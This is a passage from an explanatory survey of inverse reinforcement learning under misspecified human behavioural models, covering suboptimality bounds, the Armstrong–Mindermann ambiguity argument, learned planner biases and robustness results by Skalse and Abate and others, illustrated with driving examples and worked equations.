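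The second experiment applied the idea to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment tested whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The new method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, worse than guessing.

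Unlike maximum entropy, the new method was given a direct example of what to avoid. Its baseline was an answer in which every tool was "unknown", the same word the demonstrators used for their errors. The test answers contained wrong tools from the real list, so the model couldn't succeed just by penalising "unknown". Even so, the difference between 0.702 and 0.323 reflects the baseline as well as the bounds.

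In both experiments, Kim and colleagues compared their full method with maximum entropy, so the results don't separate the effect of the bounds from that of the selection rule. In the example with three options, the selection rule picks "only A is good" even without any bounds.

### Where the bounds come from

The user has to supply the bounds, and the answer can depend heavily on them. In the example, a bound of 1 rules out no rewards. A bound of 0.4 rules out the reward under which only A is good, and limits A's reward to about 0.87. A bound of 0 is equivalent to assuming exact optimality, and leaves only the uniform reward, because both demonstrators would have to be indifferent between the options they chose.

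Bounds that are too tight can go unnoticed, because the uniform reward satisfies any bounds, however unrealistic, and the feasible set is therefore never empty. Bounds that are too loose are safe but uninformative, and the proof that no near-optimal demonstrator is needed requires some bounds to be almost exactly right.

An accurate bound is also hard to obtain, because it measures a shortfall in the reward the observer is trying to find. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, from professionals to beginners. A team can measure how many seconds a beginner loses per lap, but this gives a bound on the lost reward only if lap time is nearly all that matters, in which case the team already knows most of the reward.

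Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown, starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching how well the result performs. This requires an independent measure of performance. In their experiments they set every bound to 0.1, even in the portal test, where the demonstrators ranged from knowing one shortcut to knowing all 20. The good results there suggest that the bounds don't always have to be exact, but the researchers knew the true reward and could check the results against it.

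## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

Suppose a driver likes fast roads but never drives past a school. The driver takes the fast road at 12 of 20 junctions and the slow road at the other 8, where the fast road passes a school. If the observer's features record speed but not schools, a maximum-entropy model predicts that the driver will take the fast road 60% of the time at every junction, so the driver looks careless despite making no mistakes. Once the observer adds a feature for schools, the same model can fit all 20 choices with almost no noise.

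A very flexible reward causes the opposite problem. Another driver always wants the fast road, but misses one turning in ten because a lorry hides the sign. With a single weight for speed, the model infers a preference for fast roads and treats the missed turning as a mistake. With a separate reward for each junction, the best fit is that the driver strongly prefers the slow road at the junction where the turning was missed, so a car that plans with this reward will deliberately take the slow road there.

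Researchers therefore can't relax the two assumptions independently. A method with a less expressive reward has to treat more behaviour as error, but making the reward more expressive means the method can fit more errors as if they were preferences. More demonstrations help the flexible reward if mistakes are random, because the driver will usually take the correct turning on later trips. They don't help if the sign is permanently hidden, and they can't add a feature that the reward is missing.

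### When none of the available rewards fits

Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't protect an observer from a missing feature. Suppose the observer of the first driver considers two possibilities, that the driver likes fast roads and that the driver dislikes them, and assumes that either kind of driver follows the preference 90% of the time. After the 20 junctions, the odds are $9^{12-8} = 6{,}561$ to 1 that the driver likes fast roads, so the observer is almost certain which explanation is better. But neither fits well, since even a driver who likes fast roads should have taken the slow road about twice, not eight times.

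In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues identify this as the reason such methods fail. Their robot also estimates how well any of its available rewards explains a person's behavior, and uses that estimate to set how much it learns from the behavior. They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and corrections in which a person pushed the arm as it moved.

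The inverse temperature can serve as a simple measure of this kind. If the observer estimates it from the 20 choices, the estimate is only 18% of the assumed value, and the odds that the driver likes fast roads fall from 6,561:1 to about 5:1. The observer still thinks this preference is probable, but is no longer sure.

A low estimate can result from either a missing feature or a careless driver, and the locations of the apparent mistakes can help distinguish the two. If the eight slow choices were random slips, the chance of them all falling at the eight junctions with schools would be about 1 in 126,000. However, someone has to know where the schools are and think to check before they can notice this pattern.

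### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

A method could try to learn both the reward and how people make mistakes from their behaviour, instead of assuming how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem can't be due to a shortage of data.

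The driver who has never noticed road A, and so always takes road B, shows the difficulty. All of these pairs produce the same trips:

| How the driver chooses | What the driver wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best road | Road B |
| Takes the worst road | Road A |
| Takes road B whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Takes the best road it has noticed, which excludes A | Road A |

The last pair is the true one. Seeing what the driver does after someone points out road A would help a person decide between these explanations, but it couldn't prove which one is right, because a driver who has the opposite preferences and always picks the worst option by those preferences behaves the same as a rational driver in every situation.

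The full argument has five steps.

1. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.
2. Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation.
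3. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One has a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour and a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing both signs gives a third, in which the planner takes the smallest reward.
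4. Reversing the signs of the true pair also adds very little to the program, so the true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
5. The true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

If this is right, favoring simpler explanations leads the observer away from the true pair. The resulting loss can be large when no reward can be ruled out, because whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible.

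This ambiguity is worse than the one from scaling and shaping, which doesn't change how policies rank in a given environment. Here the observer can't tell whether to give the person the best outcome or the worst.

### How strong is the argument?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they argue for the fifth without proving it. One example they give is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude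 that separating a person's biases from their preferences takes a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

The argument depends heavily on this step, because the result about opposite rewards is weaker than it first appears. The proof limits how much longer the program for the opposite reward can be, but doesn't show that the difference is small enough to ignore. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so if reversing the signs took ten bits, the prior would favour the true reward over its opposite by about 1,000 to 1. But if describing a person's biases takes thousands of extra bits, the prior overwhelmingly favours the absurd pairs.

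Other measures of simplicity don't clearly solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the pair whose reward favours whatever the person does. Even if the reward and planner must be about equally complex, it is easy to build another absurd pair that uses one of these tricks in half the situations and the other in the rest.

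A more promising reply is to look at how a decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites, but Alice's reasoning would show which one she has. Finding that reasoning in a computer program could be as easy as reading the code, provided the variables mean what their names suggest, but in a brain someone would first have to work out which activity represents "Bob's cards".

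People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions. Preferences can therefore still be inferred, but some information has to come from outside the observed behaviour. Examples include the known bounds on a demonstrator's error and the 10% prior chance, used earlier, that a driver had never noticed road A.

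### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much can be learned from a few such assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Consistency alone isn't enough, because someone who always picks the worst option is also consistent. They therefore also assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

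The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. It is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the planner when the rewards are known, or infer the rewards when the planner is known. If the rewards are known for some tasks, the method trains the planner on those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards for the others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

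The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in random 14-by-14 mazes. Of the six that made no random errors, one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one planned only a short way ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the methods that used known rewards had them for 7,000 of these. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

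| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents, then fixed | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents, then fixed | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 96% | 48% |

Over all 12 demonstrators, the learned planners averaged 89.5% and 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% for assuming optimality. Learning the planner helped mainly because the observer didn't have to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. When demonstrators made no random errors, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality, even if they were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals the square's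 location. That is nearly all a planner needs to know in these mazes, so they weren't a demanding test of learning biases.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. Their results support this when the observer's model of the demonstrator is nearly right, but not across all 12 demonstrators they tested. The exact planner scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. But the exact planner scored only 9% when the optimal agent's choices became noisy, and its average over all the demonstrators was 72%, lower than that of either learned planner.

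A result from Shah and colleagues shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can arise in practice. When they skipped the initial training on optimal agents, the inferred rewards became useless. In the version that adjusted the planner and rewards together, the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, yet that version predicted the demonstrators' actions in new mazes better than any other. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. The 2.6% score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what the demonstrators did.

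All of this was in simulation, where the researchers knew the true rewards. Shah and colleagues point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Which mistakes can a behavioural model tolerate?

No behavioural model of people will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. A more practical question is how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour, but simulations cover only the cases someone has tried.

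*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the question mathematically. Suppose the observer assumes one behavioural model and the demonstrator follows another. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if the assumed model were right. The assumed model is robust to this mismatch if every reward the observer could find is close enough to the true one. In the 2023 paper, two rewards are close enough if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

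By this definition, the optimality model isn't robust to any misspecification. An observer who assumes optimality treats whatever the driver does as optimal, so if it isn't, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust. It leads to the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state and takes every other action at least occasionally, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose road A is best, B is nearly as good and C is terrible, but a driver takes them on 60%, 10% and 30% of trips. The observer correctly concludes that A is best but wrongly ranks C above B, which matters only if A closes. By the stricter standard, the model is robust only to a wrong inverse temperature. The driver who never notices road A doesn't meet even the weaker condition.

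Maximum causal entropy falls in between. It is also robust to a wrong temperature by the stricter standard, but it doesn't always infer the right optimal policy when the demonstrator merely takes the best action most often. In Ziebart and colleagues' three-path example, a shared road leads to paths 1 and 2, and path 3 goes directly to the destination. Suppose path 3 is worse than the other two by 0.1. A driver who follows the per-action Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ takes the shared road slightly more than half the time. Under the causal-entropy model, the shared road would get two thirds of the traffic if all paths were equally good, because it offers two ways to continue. An observer using this model therefore attributes the extra traffic on path 3 to drivers' preference for it, and infers that it is better than the others by $\ln 2 - 0.1 \approx 0.59$.

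Under this definition of robustness to a mismatch, a tiny error in the ranking of policies counts as much as a complete reversal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) keep the definition but measure closeness as a distance between rewards that ignores scaling and shaping. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

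### Wrong temperatures, discount factors and dynamics

Assuming the wrong inverse temperature leaves this distance at zero. An observer who assumes half the true $\beta$ infers a reward twice as large, which ranks all policies in the same order. This holds only if the same temperature applies everywhere. If a driver is careful in town and careless on the motorway, an observer who assumes a single temperature will infer that the driver cares less about what happens on the motorway.

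A wrong discount factor changes how rewards now compare with rewards later, and rescaling can't correct that. Take the two-road town again and a driver who always takes the main road. Consider a reward under which moving onto the main road costs 910, each further stretch on it pays 91, leaving it pays 1,001, and staying on the side street pays nothing. For a driver who starts on the side street, joining the main road and staying there is worth

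$$-910 + \frac{0.91 \times 91}{1 - 0.91} \approx +10 \quad \text{if } \gamma = 0.91,$$

$$-910 + \frac{0.90 \times 91}{1 - 0.90} = -91 \quad \text{if } \gamma = 0.90.$$

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could infer this reward, because it makes the main road the best choice. But if the driver's real discount factor is 0.90, a car that plans with this reward and the correct factor will stay on the side street.

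The reward is a plain preference for the main road with large shaping terms added. These terms cancel out under the discount factor they were calculated for. Under any other factor, a small part of them remains, and if the terms are large enough, that part outweighs the real preference. Skalse and Abate use this to prove that a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor. The theorem covers optimality, Boltzmann rationality, maximum causal entropy and any other model that shaping doesn't affect, in every environment where actions make a difference.

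They prove the same for errors in the dynamics, the probabilities of where each action leads. Suppose a shortcut across a railway gives a reward of 1,000 if the gate is open and −1,000 if it is closed. The average reward is 0 if the gate is open half the time, but 20 if it is open 51% of the time, which could outweigh everything else the driver cares about. Human demonstrators can have false beliefs about such probabilities even when the observer knows the true ones. For example, drivers may fail to account for ice when planning a route.

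These worst cases require strange rewards. In the two-road town, allowing only rewards that depend on the current road excludes the reward with the large shaping terms. The observer then concludes that the main road is at least as good as the side street, whatever the discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the class of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the class still contains the true reward. Their 2023 paper shows that the models' tolerance for other kinds of misspecification largely carries over to smaller classes, such as linear rewards. Restricting the reward can thus make an imperfect behavioural model safer to use. But if the restriction leaves out something the driver cares about, such as schools, it causes errors that a more flexible reward would have avoided.

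### Do small errors stay small?

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a slightly wrong behavioural model can ruin the inferred reward, even if it predicts behaviour almost perfectly. They construct small, worst-case biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model tightens this bound. They check these results in discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data.

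According to Skalse and Abate, many of these results assume that a single reward fits the data best and that the likelihood is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that its logarithm curves down steeply enough on every side of its peak. Suppose a driver choosing between two roads takes road A with probability $p$, so that the inferred preference for A is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An error that moves $p$ from 0.90 to 0.91 changes this preference from 2.20 to 2.31, but an error one-twentieth as large, from 0.999 to 0.9995, changes it from 6.91 to 7.60. When behaviour is nearly deterministic, the likelihood is almost flat over a wide range of large preferences, so a tiny error in the model can move the peak a long way.

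Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia don't establish whether typical problems meet this condition. They also object to measuring the error as the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. By this measure, doubling every reward produces a large error without changing any preference, and two lists of tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close together even though they imply opposite preferences.

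Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic result with their own measure. For any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. A driver with $\beta = 1$ who prefers A by 0.02 takes it on 50.5% of trips, and one who prefers B by 0.02 takes A on 49.5%. A slight error in the model, or a slightly unrepresentative record of trips, is enough to make one driver look like the other.

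If these drivers really care so little, mixing them up does little harm, and a reward that ignores scale exaggerates it. But a very careless driver who strongly prefers A would also take it on 50.5% of trips, and would lose a lot if a car always took B.

The optimistic and pessimistic results can therefore both be right. Hong and Bhatia's bound applies when the data determine the reward well, which is more likely when the reward has few weights and the demonstrations show the effect of each. Skalse and Abate's result covers all rewards, including those that barely affect behaviour. Neither result lets a user tell from demonstrations alone how wrong the behavioural model is.

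### A bias that more demonstrations don't remove

Some ambiguity disappears when an observer sees the same person act in different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. A robotics laboratory could, for instance, change the friction of an object before asking for another demonstration. In tests on 100 random mazes, a learner that chose this way from the start performed as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100.

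The simulated demonstrators in these tests followed the assumed noise model exactly. In an appendix to the paper, Villin and colleagues analyse what happens when they don't. They keep the reward linear, and assume that the demonstrator acts as if it had a reward near the true one. This could describe a person who slightly misunderstands the task. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the learner's shortfall in a new environment from the same set is then at most

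$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $C$ depends on the problem, and $\varepsilon$ is the demonstrator's own largest suboptimality gap in any of the environments. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the second doesn't. In their words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

For instance, if a person thinks speed matters 10% more than it does, their demonstrations show how someone with that belief would drive. More demonstrations give a more precise estimate of the mistaken weight, and choosing the environments well only gets the learner to that estimate sooner.

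Villin and colleagues also count a wrong temperature as a bias, although Skalse and Abate find it harmless. They differ because Villin and colleagues' performance measure includes a bonus for randomness, so the size of the reward affects how random the best policy is. An inferred reward that is twice as large as it should be ranks ordinary policies correctly but makes the learner less random than is best under this measure. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so it is 25 times as large for an error of 50% as for one of 10%.

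Under this result, a small bias in the demonstrator adds only a loss of similar size, not the near-reversal of preferences possible in Skalse and Abate's worst cases. But the result holds only if a single nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. The driver who has never noticed road A doesn't meet this condition if A is much better than B. The driver takes A in a town where it is clearly signposted and B where the sign is missing. If the features don't record the sign, no single reward explains both choices, so the bound doesn't apply.
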